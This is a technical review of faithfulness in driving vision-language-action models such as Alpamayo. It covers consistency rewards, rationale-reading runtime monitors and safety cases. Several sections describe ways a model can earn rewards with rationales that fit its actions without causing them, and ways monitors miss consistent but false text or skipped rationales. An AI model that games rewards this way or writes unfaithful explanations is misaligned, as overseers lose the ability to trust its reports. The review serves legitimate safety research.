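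With the reasoning reward alone, the rationale's grade rose by 45% while its consistency with the action fell. NVIDIA attributes this to fluent explanations with no causal connection to the action. A simpler possibility is that the text became more like the reference labels without a corresponding change in the trajectory. In either case, a higher grade for the rationale is not evidence that the car will follow it.

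### Two ways to earn the same reward

Suppose a traffic light turns yellow. The model writes "stop" in half of its runs and "keep going" in the other half. Whichever it writes, its trajectory brakes half the time. The text and the trajectory therefore agree in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of runs.

Training could raise agreement between the text and the action to 100% by teaching the decoder to follow whichever word the model has written, which would make the text a mediator. It could also teach the model to write "stop" and brake every time, producing both outputs directly from the images. Both solutions earn the same reward, but in the second the text has no influence on the action.

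A model can also earn more reward by changing only its text. If the decoder brakes in 90% of runs regardless of the rationale, a model that always writes "stop" will agree with its trajectory 90% of the time. Writing the text first doesn't prevent this. The model already has the images and ego history that will determine the trajectory, so it can learn to predict its manoeuvre and write a reason to fit.

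When the text for a scene varies between runs, the reward should favour actions that depend on the text, because the decoder can match varying text only by using it. This effect weakens as the model's text becomes more uniform.

Some other consistency rewards are easier to satisfy. The reward in *WorkDrive* (2026), which trains models to drive through roadworks, multiplies a score for correct format by a score for agreement between the stated manoeuvre and the trajectory's mean curvature. It has no term for accuracy or safety, so a model that wrote "go straight" and drove straight into the cones could earn full marks. Mean curvature is also a doubtful measure of some manoeuvres:

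mean curvature = change in heading / distance travelled

After a complete lane change on a straight road, the car faces the same way as before, so the mean curvature of its path is zero, just as it would be if the car had stayed in its lane.

The rule-based validator in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) compares the verbs in the rationale with the model's final action label, such as "decelerate". Because it checks only these two outputs, it would not detect a path that departs from the label.

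*STEER* (2026) uses a yes-or-no reward for agreement between the text and the action. It also compares two approaches to the same prompt. The model sometimes reasons before it plans and sometimes plans directly, and training favours the approach with the better outcome. This encourages written reasoning only when it helps, but the text can help without accurately describing how the model made its decision.

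### What changed between Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5

Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing the text had effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5, and Manalu and colleagues also found that 1.5 responded more than R1 to a false decision. These results suggest that 1.5 did not merely learn to write text that fits its trajectories, because replacing the text should then have affected it no more than R1.

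Agreement improved less consistently. On VLADriveBench, it rose from 59% in R1 to 95% in 1.5 within 10 metres of a stop sign, but fell from 62% to 50% within 10 metres of a green light. The benchmark's scoring penalises early braking, so some of these differences may be artefacts. The reward targeted agreement, but the clearest difference between the releases is in the text's influence.

There are other possible causes besides reinforcement learning and the new backbone. NVIDIA's overview of the model family also lists navigation guidance, text-steered planning, flexible camera counts and question answering as additions in 1.5. Text-steered planning is a serious alternative explanation, because a model that learns to adjust its path to "turn left in 200m" may become more responsive to words in general.

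Testing Alpamayo 1.5 with the same text replacements immediately before and immediately after reinforcement learning would settle this. Testing the next generation, Alpamayo 2 Super, can't substitute for that comparison. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, Alpamayo 2 Super also had reinforcement learning, but it has a different and much larger backbone.

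### Training that makes the words necessary

SimLingo, a driving model by Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), learns from instructions paired with matching actions. *Commit2Drive* describes this as training the planner on simulated alternative futures. One recorded scene can appear with several instructions, for example to slow down, keep speed or change lanes, each with its own trajectory.

In such data, the images no longer determine the right answer. Suppose each scene has three equally common instructions. A model that ignores the words can give the correct trajectory a probability of at most 1/3 on average, so its training loss cannot fall below

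−log(1/3) = 1.10

A model that uses the instruction can bring the loss close to zero. This loss is a stronger incentive to use the text than a reward for agreement, because the model cannot predict the instruction from the scene.

SimLingo learns this way to follow instructions from outside. The model writes a rationale itself, from the same scene that the planner can already use, and the planner may not treat that text as an instruction. Following a command is also easier than working out what a described event requires. In *CausalDriveBench*, SimLingo's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 80.4% of cases when the prompt described a hypothetical change to the scene. The benchmark may have suited SimLingo badly, since the model's average error was already 4.65 metres in the unchanged scenes.

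Counterfactual VLA, by Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), uses text to revise a plan before the car carries it out. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the model outputs an action, generates text predicting what would happen if the car took it, and outputs a corrected action if the result would be unsafe. At the crosswalk, it might first choose to keep speed, predict that the car would reach the pedestrian, and change the action to slowing down.

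With this design, an experimenter could easily test whether the written correction affects the action by decoding one trajectory from the first proposal and another from the correction, with the same images and seed. If both trajectories braked equally hard, the correction would not have caused the braking. Even if they differed, some doubt would remain about the first proposal, since a model trained on examples of corrections might learn to write a bad proposal and then correct it, even when it could have written a good one at first. VLADriveBench did not cover models of this kind.

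### A critic for every step of the rationale

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) argues that agreement between the stated manoeuvre and the trajectory is too weak a target. A rationale can contain the right manoeuvre and still describe the scene wrongly or give a reason that doesn't support the decision.

The researchers first ran a human evaluation of the Alpamayo family, using 200 scenes to compare a model trained with reinforcement learning to a baseline trained without it. For each scene, an annotator judged whether the two models' rationales differed in substance and whether each fitted the image. The researchers then compared the models' trajectory errors, separately for sideways and forward motion.

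Sideways error fell most reliably when the annotator preferred the new rationale, but it also fell when the annotator preferred the old one and when both were equally poor. Better driving was therefore not a dependable sign of better reasoning. The evaluation divides only 200 scenes into six categories, which is too few to establish much more. It also measures how well the rationales fit the scene, not whether the trajectories depended on them.

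For their own planner, Foutter and colleagues used a rationale with three parts: a scene description, a justification and an action label. They trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to estimate whether each of five pairs is consistent:

- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the action label
- the action label and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory

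Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 40,000 training examples. Half came from Gemini's own annotations and the planner's outputs, and the other half contained deliberate errors, such as a justification taken from another scene. On 100 examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority label from four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio, a smaller model, then matched Gemini's labels on new examples with a balanced accuracy of 87%.

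The paper's description of the second check differs from its instructions to Gemini, which are to compare the justification with the image and ignore the scene description. The labels therefore don't show whether the justification follows from the description, which is one of the links the critic is supposed to enforce.

During reinforcement learning, the planner received this reward:

reward = −ADE + Σ log(probability that the pair is consistent) + format score

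Because of the logarithm, one clear contradiction lowers the sum sharply. The sum is −4.81 if four pairs have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.01, but only −1.12 if all five have a probability of 0.8.

Foutter and colleagues say that, assuming a perfect judge, a rationale must pass all five checks to be faithful. This is too strong, because a model that brakes for a mailbox it has mistaken for a pedestrian would fail the first check even if its rationale was faithful. The critic rewards accurate perception as well as consistency. Both are desirable, but a failed check doesn't prove that a rationale is unfaithful.

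### Rival rewards on German roads

The researchers trained five versions of the planner from the same starting point, using about 100,000 American scenes. Besides the Pinocchio reward, they tried four others:

- *ADE* rewards only closeness to the human driver's trajectory.
- *VLM-Judge* uses a general vision-language model to compare the output with a reference, following NVIDIA's grading instructions.
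- *ADE-Reason* rewards text that makes the planner's own trajectory more probable than it would be without the text.
- *ADE-Swap* rewards a trajectory that is more probable after the planner's own text than after text for a different manoeuvre.

They tested the planners on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini as the judge of consistency.

| Training reward | ADE | All checks passed | Description fits image | Trajectory fits action label | Trajectory fits justification |
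|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| ADE | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| VLM-Judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| ADE-Reason | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| ADE-Swap | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio had the highest overall consistency, but its trajectory error was about 4% higher than with ADE alone. Most of its advantage over VLM-Judge came from trajectories that fitted the text better, while VLM-Judge produced more accurate scene descriptions. On about 15,000 American scenes, its lead over VLM-Judge was smaller, at 64.8% against 62.4%. Gemini supplied both Pinocchio's training labels and the final scores, so some of the lead may reflect biases specific to Gemini's scoring.

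Rewarding accuracy alone raised consistency by almost 16 points, even though the reward did not depend on the text. Better driving can raise agreement by itself, as in the example of the two unconnected networks.

ADE-Reason and ADE-Swap are closer to a reward for causal influence, because both compare the trajectory's probability under different text. Neither did much for consistency, but this is weak evidence against the idea. The ADE-Reason formula is

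reward = tanh(10 × [log p(trajectory | scene, text) − log p(trajectory | scene)])

A difference of 0.2 in the brackets already gives a reward of 0.96 out of 1. The logarithms add up over 24 waypoints, so larger differences are probably common. If most outputs in a group score close to 1, the model has little to learn from.

Consistency scores would also fail to measure much of what ADE-Swap is meant to improve, because a planner could come to depend more on its text without agreeing with it more often, as may have happened in Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues did not replace the text in any of the trained planners, so their results cannot show which reward gave the text the most influence. They acknowledge that a planner can pass every check while computing its trajectory without using the rationale.

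The test on 66 scenes with painted-in hazards came closest to a causal test. The Pinocchio planner's trajectory responded suitably in 31.8% of scenes, against 24.2% with the ADE reward and 21.2% with VLM-Judge. But text and trajectory both responded, and were consistent, in only five scenes (7.6%), compared with three each for ADE, VLM-Judge and Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo is therefore a difference of two scenes, which could easily be due to chance.

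### The cost on causal questions

Training for agreement might also damage a model's general ability to reason about causes. *CausalDriveBench* compared four driving models with general-purpose models that have the same or a closely related backbone.

| General model | Driving model | Accuracy on causal questions | Reinforcement-learning reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenREAD | 66.0% → 63.8% | Correct answers and trajectory accuracy |
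| InternVL-3.5-8B | RecogDrive | 62.9% → 54.3% | Driving score, with the language model frozen |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | UniDrive-VLA | 66.0% → 54.9% | None listed |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Alpamayo 1.5 | 70.6% → 36.9% | Reasoning, consistency and trajectory quality |

The losses range from 2.3 to 33.7 points. The paper suggests that Alpamayo's consistency reward ties its reasoning to typical driving, so the model can no longer reason about unusual situations. OpenREAD's training, by contrast, rewarded correct answers regardless of the model's trajectory.

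The evidence for this explanation is thin. It rests on three models with different data, architectures and training, and the paper concedes that it retrained none of them with another reward. The main text attributes the gap between OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA entirely to reward design, but the appendix does not include UniDrive-VLA among the models trained with reinforcement learning. RecogDrive lost 8.7 points although its language model was frozen during that stage, so earlier driving training can be costly too. (Its backbone is also InternVL3, not the 3.5 version in the comparison.)

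Alpamayo's score is also below chance, so at least 8.9 points of its loss must come from something other than lost knowledge, such as the answer format. OpenREAD's small loss has a simple explanation, since its reinforcement learning included answering driving questions.

Comparing Alpamayo 1, which had no reinforcement learning, with its own backbone would help show whether the consistency reward causes the losses on causal questions. If Alpamayo 1 lost about as much as version 1.5, the reward would be an unlikely cause. The current results show that driving training can come with large losses on these questions, but not that rewards for agreement cause them.

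### When the text is wrong

Successful training would create a new risk, because errors in the text would then affect how the car drives. Nguyen and colleagues produced collisions this way with a false statement that the road was clear. They describe a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness, since text that has little influence on the car does little harm when it is wrong but also explains little.

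In the weighted planner from the text-replacement section, a false rationale raised the planned speed near a pedestrian from 3 to 4.4 metres per second. If the text had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2, the same rationale would raise it to 8.6.

Giving the rationale more influence over the action can also help, because a correct rationale can compensate for a mistake elsewhere in the planner. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the text is right when the rest of the planner is wrong, which none of these studies measured.

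Nguyen and colleagues suggest either detecting false text before it reaches the decoder or limiting its influence on safety-critical decisions. One way to limit it would be to let the text slow the car but never speed it up:

planned speed = min(speed from the scene, speed from the text)

With this rule, the false statement that the road is clear would leave the planned speed at 3 metres per second. An invented obstacle could still stop the car, which is dangerous in fast traffic and could leave the car stuck. The designer might therefore also limit how hard the car can brake in response to text alone. The rule that Jain and colleagues tested similarly let stated facts rule out paths but not propose them.

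A design like this would also record when the text determined the planned speed, which happens when the speed from the text is lower than the speed from the scene. If the speed from the scene is lower, the rationale did not determine the planned speed, even if it described the same manoeuvre. But the speed from the scene has to come from a planner without access to the text, and training alone cannot guarantee that the car obeys the limit. *Commit2Drive* observes that guaranteed constraints come mainly from rule-based components outside the VLA.

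Steering is harder to limit in this way. Slowing down is usually safer than speeding up, but neither left nor right is usually the safer direction, and a false sentence could steer the car towards a cyclist on either side.

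## Reading the rationale while the car drives

A *runtime monitor* is a program that runs alongside a driving model and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, so that a backup system can slow the car or a person can take over. A monitor that reads the rationale can work even if the text doesn't cause the action, as long as the text differs detectably when the car is about to drive badly.

For example, fog might hide the car ahead. In a common cause structure, the same poor image features would produce both the sentence "Keep lane since the road is clear" and a trajectory that fails to slow down. Deleting the sentence would not change the trajectory, but a sudden switch to that sentence could still alert a monitor. Text that fully controls the trajectory can be less useful for monitoring. If the model accelerates because it has wrongly written that the road is clear, the text and the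 action match, so a monitor that compares them would not detect the error.

*Recall* is the share of dangerous cases in which an alarm sounds, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases in which it sounds, and *precision* is the share of alarms that sound in dangerous cases.

### Text that changes in fog and noise

In *Lost in Fog* (May 2026), Priyadershi tested whether a change in Alpamayo-R1's text could serve as an alarm. The model processed 1,996 clips from PhysicalAI-AV with the original images and under each of eight disturbances: four levels of random noise, darkening, brightening, light fog and heavy fog. Each disturbance affected every camera, and the random seed stayed the same. This gave 15,968 comparisons between a disturbed run and the original. The text counted as changed if even one word differed, which happened in 34% of the comparisons.

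The disturbed trajectory deviated from the original by 21.8 metres on average when the text changed and by 4.1 metres when it did not. These figures do not mean that the car would have ended up 21.8 metres away. The paper defines the deviation as the L2 norm between two trajectories of 64 points, which is

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

where dᵢ is the distance between the two trajectories at point i. If every point moves by 2.7 metres, the deviation is 8 × 2.7, or about 21.8 metres. The averages of 21.8 and 4.1 metres therefore correspond to an ADE of at most 2.7 and 0.5 metres.

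The model's accuracy supports this reading. Its trajectories were on average 2.0 metres from the human driver's path without disturbance and 2.1 metres with it, so the two sets were at most about 4.1 metres apart on average. The mean deviation over all comparisons was 10.2 metres, which would be impossible if this were an average distance per point.

The ratio of about five to one still holds and is substantial. But the paper also treats any deviation above 5 metres as an unsafe event and describes it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. By the same arithmetic, that threshold corresponds to an average shift of about 0.6 metres or less, which is often harmless. Even the heaviest noise, which pushed 70.6% of trajectories past the threshold, increased the average distance from the human path only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. The experiment therefore shows that changed text tends to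 accompany a changed plan, but it provides much less evidence about whether the new plan is dangerous.

### Two correlations, 0.99 and 0.53

Priyadershi reports two correlations between changes in the text and deviations in the trajectory, 0.99 and 0.53. The higher figure is the correlation between the share of texts that changed and the average deviation under each of eight disturbances, so it is based on only eight data points. Heavy noise changed 52.7% of the texts and light fog 16.9%, and heavy noise also moved the trajectories more. Averaging over 1,996 clips removes nearly all the variation between clips. The remaining variation comes mostly from the strength of the disturbance, which affects both the text and the trajectory.

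The correlation of 0.53 is across individual runs, which are what a monitor has to judge. Squaring it gives 0.28, so whether the text changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far the trajectory moved. An engineer could use the 0.99 figure to rank types of bad weather by how much they disrupt the model, but it would not help much in deciding whether to trust the plan the car has just produced.

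The link across individual runs also holds within single types of disturbance, with correlations from 0.38 for the heaviest noise to 0.64 for light fog, so it is not just a result of pooling mild and severe disturbances. The correlation was weakest where the images were worst, which is a drawback for an alarm.

With the 5-metre threshold, the alarm had a recall of 64.7%, a false-alarm rate of 10.2% and a precision of 83.2%. It missed about 2,470 of the 7,000 large deviations because the text had not changed at all. These misses make up about 15% of all runs, close to the 14.3% rate of silent failures that Mayumu and colleagues found with blurred images, although the two studies may use very different thresholds.

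The precision would be much lower in ordinary driving. Large deviations occurred in 44% of the disturbed runs, so an alarm had a good chance of being right. If they occurred in 1% of cases and the other two rates stayed the same, precision would be

(0.01 × 0.647) / (0.01 × 0.647 + 0.99 × 0.102) = 0.06

About 94 of every 100 alarms would then be false.

### No clean copy on the road

A car in fog has only foggy images, so it can't check whether its text would differ in clear air. Priyadershi acknowledges this and doesn't claim to have built a monitor a car could use.

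The paper suggests comparing each rationale with the ones just before it and raising an alarm if the text changes when the scene hasn't. The monitor would need its own way to tell whether the scene has changed, because a rationale should change when, for example, a pedestrian steps out. It would also miss a rationale that stays wrong in the same way, as could happen for minutes in steady fog. The car would also have to fix the random seed, since Alpamayo-R1's text often varies with the seed alone.

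Comparing meanings instead of exact words would avoid some false alarms, but it could miss important changes. On the paper's similarity measure, a sentence about keeping distance from the lead vehicle scored above 0.85 out of 1 against one about keeping the lane because the road is clear, even though the difference is critical when the car is closing in on another.

Another proposal is to train a small classifier to predict large deviations from the text alone. The wording offers few obvious clues, because the model produced equally confident statements that the lane was clear from clean and corrupted images. A third proposal is to disturb the live images slightly and check whether the output changes. This requires running the model at least twice, but it needs no clean copy because it compares runs on the current camera images. The paper tested none of these methods.

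### Comparing the text with the planned manoeuvre

*Drive the Thoughts*, first published in August 2026, avoids the problem of the missing copy by treating the rationale as a specification. If the text is "change lanes to the left", the trajectory should do that. The car has both the text and the trajectory at every planning step, so a monitor can compare them.

Yu and colleagues built three versions for Alpamayo 1.5. The simplest is the set of fixed rules that found only 9 of 26 mismatches. The next gives a *judge*, usually a language model, the rationale and the planned position, speed and acceleration at 0.8-second intervals. The judge scores how well the rationale matches the plan from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

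The third version, the *lane-aware* monitor, adds the trajectory's position relative to its lane. From a detailed map, it lists the routes that the car could take from its current position and picks the one with the smallest sum

e₀² + e₁² + … + e₆₄²

where eₖ is the sideways distance between point k of the trajectory and the centre of the lane. The judge then receives these distances as well, so that it doesn't mistake a bend in the road for a swerve.

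Choosing the route that best fits the trajectory could hide a mismatch between the trajectory and the rationale. If the rationale is about going straight on but the trajectory turns right, the best-fitting route also turns right, and the trajectory appears well centred in its lane. The judge can still notice the turn from the raw positions and the change in heading, but not from the lane distances.

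Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on the 100 pairs whose rationales people had already judged sound. The trajectory did not match the text in 26 of these pairs. Separately, the annotators marked 9 of the 100 trajectories as unsafe. The table shows the alarms raised by some of the monitors and by two others that do not take the text as input.

| Monitor and judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms on matching pairs (of 74) | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | Safe trajectories flagged (of 91) |
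|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Raw positions, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 |
| SelfOracle (unusual camera images) | – | – | 3 | 16 |
| Time Headway (road users nearby) | – | – | 4 | 33 |

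With the best judge, the lane-aware monitor found 81% of the mismatches and raised a false alarm on 5% of the matching pairs. The lane information affected accuracy more than the size of the judge did. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, was more accurate overall with the lane information than Claude Opus 5.5 was without it.

Some of the remaining errors came from judges reading the text too literally. One judge rejected a "stop" because the nearly stationary car was creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. Others rejected "keep distance to the lead vehicle" because the car sped up slightly, although their input did not include the distance to that vehicle. Following another vehicle is one of the most common decisions in the model's text, so the missing distance is a large gap in what the monitor can check.

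### From mismatch to danger

Most of the trajectories that didn't match their rationales in this study were still safe. Annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). A mismatch is a useful warning sign, but even with a perfect mismatch detector, only about one in four alarms would involve an unsafe trajectory.

The lane-aware monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories with every judge. Of the two monitors that ignore the text, SelfOracle, which looks for camera images unlike those in its training data, flagged at most 3. Time Headway, which raises an alarm when another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds, flagged 4. Both are simple methods, so the comparison is weak. Yu and colleagues note that stronger safety monitors need information that their simulator doesn't provide, such as the state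 of traffic lights. With only nine unsafe cases, the 95% confidence interval for the lane-aware monitor's recall runs from about 40% to 97%.

To get more unsafe cases, the researchers ran the model in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and kept 15 examples of an unsafe trajectory with a sound rationale. In ten of these, the trajectory did not match the rationale. The monitors with judges flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, compared with 4 for Time Headway and at most 2 for SelfOracle. The lane information made no clear difference on these scenes. The labels were less certain, since the second annotator agreed that the rationale was sound in only 13 of the 19 candidates.

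The biggest obstacle to using such a monitor in a car is that annotators had removed the bad rationales before the published detection rates were measured. They discarded 50 of the original 150 pairs of rationale and trajectory, including 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories. A car has no annotator to discard bad text before the monitor reads it. If the model wrongly describes the road as clear and then plans to accelerate, the monitor will probably find that the text and the trajectory match.

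The two kinds of monitor miss different failures. An alarm based on changes in the text cannot detect a silent failure, because the text stays the same. Comparing the text with the trajectory might detect it, but only if the car no longer performs the stated manoeuvre. A plan to stop two metres later, beyond the crosswalk, still matches "stop for the pedestrian". If fog changes both outputs from "keep distance" to "keep lane", the comparison detects no mismatch, but the change in the text could raise an alarm. Running both monitors might therefore help, but neither study tested this.

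### Fast enough to act on

Alpamayo produces about ten plans per second. The fixed rules take 2 milliseconds to check one, but they are the least accurate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds with the lane information, in which time a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 37 metres. Qwen3.5-4B took about 30 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, mostly because it wrote thousands of words of reasoning before giving a score.

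Jev 1.14, which only chooses among fixed answers, took 0.10 seconds per check but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate judge, but Yu and colleagues did not time it, so the study does not show whether it can run ten checks per second.

A car may not need to check every plan, since consecutive plans overlap by several seconds. Waiting for a second alarm could also filter out brief errors. In 92 cases with enough history, requiring two alarms in a row raised the precision of the monitor with Qwen3.5-4B from 58% to 88%, but lowered its recall from 88% to 60%. The researchers suggest matching the threshold to the response. An alarm that triggers emergency braking should be precise, while one that only saves the plan for later review can be wrong much more often. All these tests used recorded outputs, so they don't show whether acting on the alarms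 would prevent collisions.

### Whether a car writes the text at all

All of these monitors work only if the model in the car writes a rationale. In its overview of the Alpamayo family, NVIDIA advertises the rationales as making driving decisions auditable. But it intends these models to teach smaller ones that run in the car. If a smaller model learns only their trajectories, the rationales available for audit will come from the teacher and not from the model that is driving.

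Larger models have written rationales on board in tests. The overview mentions urban road tests of Alpamayo-R1 with a delay of 99 milliseconds, and *Training Cars to Reason* reports that figure for an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation graphics card. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)* provides instructions for running the released model on an edge device, where it generates its language output before the action expert runs. On-board text is therefore technically possible, but its speed depends heavily on the hardware and software. Priyadershi needed 8 to 15 seconds per sample with the same released model on a data-centre processor.

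On 10 November 2026, NVIDIA introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model meant to run in the car. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it has a language backbone of about 2 billion parameters, runs on the company's DRIVE AGX Thor vehicle computer, and writes a Chain of Causation only when needed, to save computing time in routine driving. An AI-generated summary on the same page gives a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to trajectory, which would allow five or six plans per second if the car computes them one after another.

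According to *英伟达博客发声*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), the model outputs a single special token instead of a rationale in situations it treats as routine, then computes the trajectory as usual. It learns during training when to skip the rationale, and NVIDIA has disclosed no separate component that assesses risk.

This leaves a monitor with no sentence to read for much of a drive. It could also hide a dangerous kind of mistake. In one *Lost in Fog* example, noisy images made Alpamayo-R1 lose track of the car ahead, and its rationale changed to keeping the lane on the grounds that no critical road user needed attention. A model that can omit the rationale might mark such a scene as routine. A monitor could still check the token, for example by raising an alarm if a separate detector finds a pedestrian ahead or if the trajectory brakes hard in a scene marked routine.

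NVIDIA also has a model called AlpaJudge that scores rationales to select training data and provide rewards, but it is not an on-board monitor. One version compares the rationale with a reference explanation, which doesn't exist for a new scene. The other receives the car's future actions as part of its input, according to the Leiphone article.

Skipping the text may make the model drive worse, but the evidence conflicts. When Priyadershi limited Alpamayo-R1's text to one token, its average distance from the human path rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, and it rose most in lane changes. The model had learned to write a full sentence first, so the unfamiliar input may have caused some of the increase. Priyadershi suggests filler text of the same length as a better control. In the KITScenes LongTail experiments, however, Alpamayo 1.5 planned slightly better without its reasoning. Neither result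 applies directly to Alpamayo 2 Edge, which learned to drive both with and without text.

### What carmakers have made public

There is much less evidence about cars already on the road. *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026), an article in 中国汽车报 (China Automotive News), lists VLA systems among the popular features of newly launched cars. It repeats the argument that such a system can help engineers and users understand its decisions by explaining them in words. But it names no manufacturer and gives no example of an explanation from a moving car, so it doesn't establish whether a car from Li Auto or XPeng, for instance, generates rationales as it drives, shows them to passengers, or was only trained on them.

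Research models also don't establish whether the software in Waymo's or Wayve's cars writes rationales, because a company's research model may differ from its production software. Hwang and colleagues suggested that Waymo's EMMA could skip its rationale when time is short. Yu and colleagues cite LINGO-2, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2024, as a model that can output commentary along with a trajectory. Unless a company states what its production software writes, an outside assessor can't assume that there is any text to monitor.

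### A robotaxi whose explanations are part of the planner

Motional, a robotaxi company, and MIT published a different approach in *Nature* in September 2026. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, produces named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", rather than sentences. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers inserted a module into the middle of an existing neural planner to convert the planner's internal features into these concepts. The last part of the planner has to use the concepts to choose the car's action, and the car displays them at the same time.

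The explanations therefore lie on the path to the action. Tomov (2026), Motional's senior researcher on the project, says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final stage acts only on the concepts. None of the VLAs described earlier enforces this causal chain, because their decoders can also use the images or the ego history. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled examples to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov reports that its driving performance was within 1% of leading planners'.

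Being on the path doesn't guarantee that each concept means what its name suggests. If the module passes on graded scores, the score for "close to cyclist" could also carry other information useful for planning, as ORION's planning token can. A fixed list of concepts can also leave out the real reason. If the car brakes for a mattress on the road and the list has no concept for debris, the display can only show another concept or nothing.

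The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The explanation on the display had been a stopped vehicle ahead, although no vehicle was there. Removing the cone disproved the driver's explanation and was consistent with the displayed one. This is stronger support for the displayed explanation than a person finding it convincing.

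In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not responding to the cyclist. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. After noticing this, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist. The example also shows that an explanation from the planner alone is limited, because it leaves out the separate system that stopped the car. A VLA's rationale would have the same limit in a car with a backup braking system.

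MIT News reports that the road tests took place on a private track and that a larger online study used simulations of real situations from Las Vegas. In that study, people without special training also predicted the car's behaviour significantly better with the explanations. Tomov says the car also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas, so the two accounts differ on where it drove. Tomov describes the planner in the tests as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. Neither MIT News nor Tomov says that Motional's commercial robotaxis use CW-Net.

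## What a safety argument can and cannot take from rationales

A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at crosswalks in daylight". The developer supports the claim with *evidence*, such as test-track results, and an *argument* that explains why the evidence supports it. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument. For example, if every pedestrian on the test track was an adult, the car might not stop for children. The developer then has to test with children or narrow the claim to adults.

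In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025) ties a safety case to a specific application in a specific operating environment, so results from dry suburban streets don't automatically support a safety claim about driving in a city centre in the rain.

Developers could use rationales in a safety case in at least five ways. The least demanding is to find faults during development. They could also use rationales to choose test scenes, raise alarms while the car drives, reconstruct an accident, or show that the car acts for the right reasons.

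### Finding faults and choosing scenes to test

Rationales can help engineers find faults even if the text doesn't control the car. Odd text only has to point to a real problem some of the time, because an engineer checks each lead. The evidence supports this use. For example, ORION described a nonexistent car 30 metres ahead so regularly that anyone reading its output would have noticed.

Rationales can also expose errors that a trajectory hides. Yu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 mistook a vehicle in the next lane for one in its own, yet its trajectory could still have been safe. The mistake might matter only later, if the other vehicle brakes and the car needlessly brakes too. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists such phantom braking among the dangers of hallucinated objects. An engineer who reads the rationale can simulate that situation. If the car brakes, the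 misreading affects the driving. Otherwise, the error may be confined to the text.

A correct rationale is much weaker evidence that there are no faults. An incorrect rationale can also mislead engineers about where a fault lies, as in the hypothetical cyclist example from Barez and colleagues.

Choosing test scenes by their text helps only if failures are more common where the text looks suspicious. The hand-checked sample from Yu and colleagues offers some support for this, since seven of its nine unsafe plans were among the 26 that didn't match their text.

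Scenes chosen this way can't be the whole test set. Suppose the text looks suspicious in 5% of scenes, and the car fails in 2% of those and in 0.1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00195

or about 0.2%. A developer who tested only the suspicious scenes would overestimate the failure rate tenfold. Fixing every failure in those scenes would still leave about half of all failures, because the others occur where the text looks normal. The developer therefore also needs a random sample of scenes.

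### Alarms and accident investigations

Rationales can serve as a run-time alarm only if the text differs detectably when the car is about to do something dangerous, early enough for a backup system to act and without too many false alarms. The evidence for this use is promising but incomplete, mainly because the best detection rates were measured after people had removed the bad rationales.

A safety case can give a monitor credit only for the failures it is likely to catch:

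remaining failure rate = failure rate × (1 − recall)

If the model plans something unsafe in 1 of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, the lane-aware monitor, with a recall of 7 in 9, would miss about 2 unsafe plans per 100,000 encounters. At a recall of 40%, the low end of its confidence interval, it would miss 6. A cautious assessor would assume 6, and would also want evidence that the backup system responds safely to each alarm.

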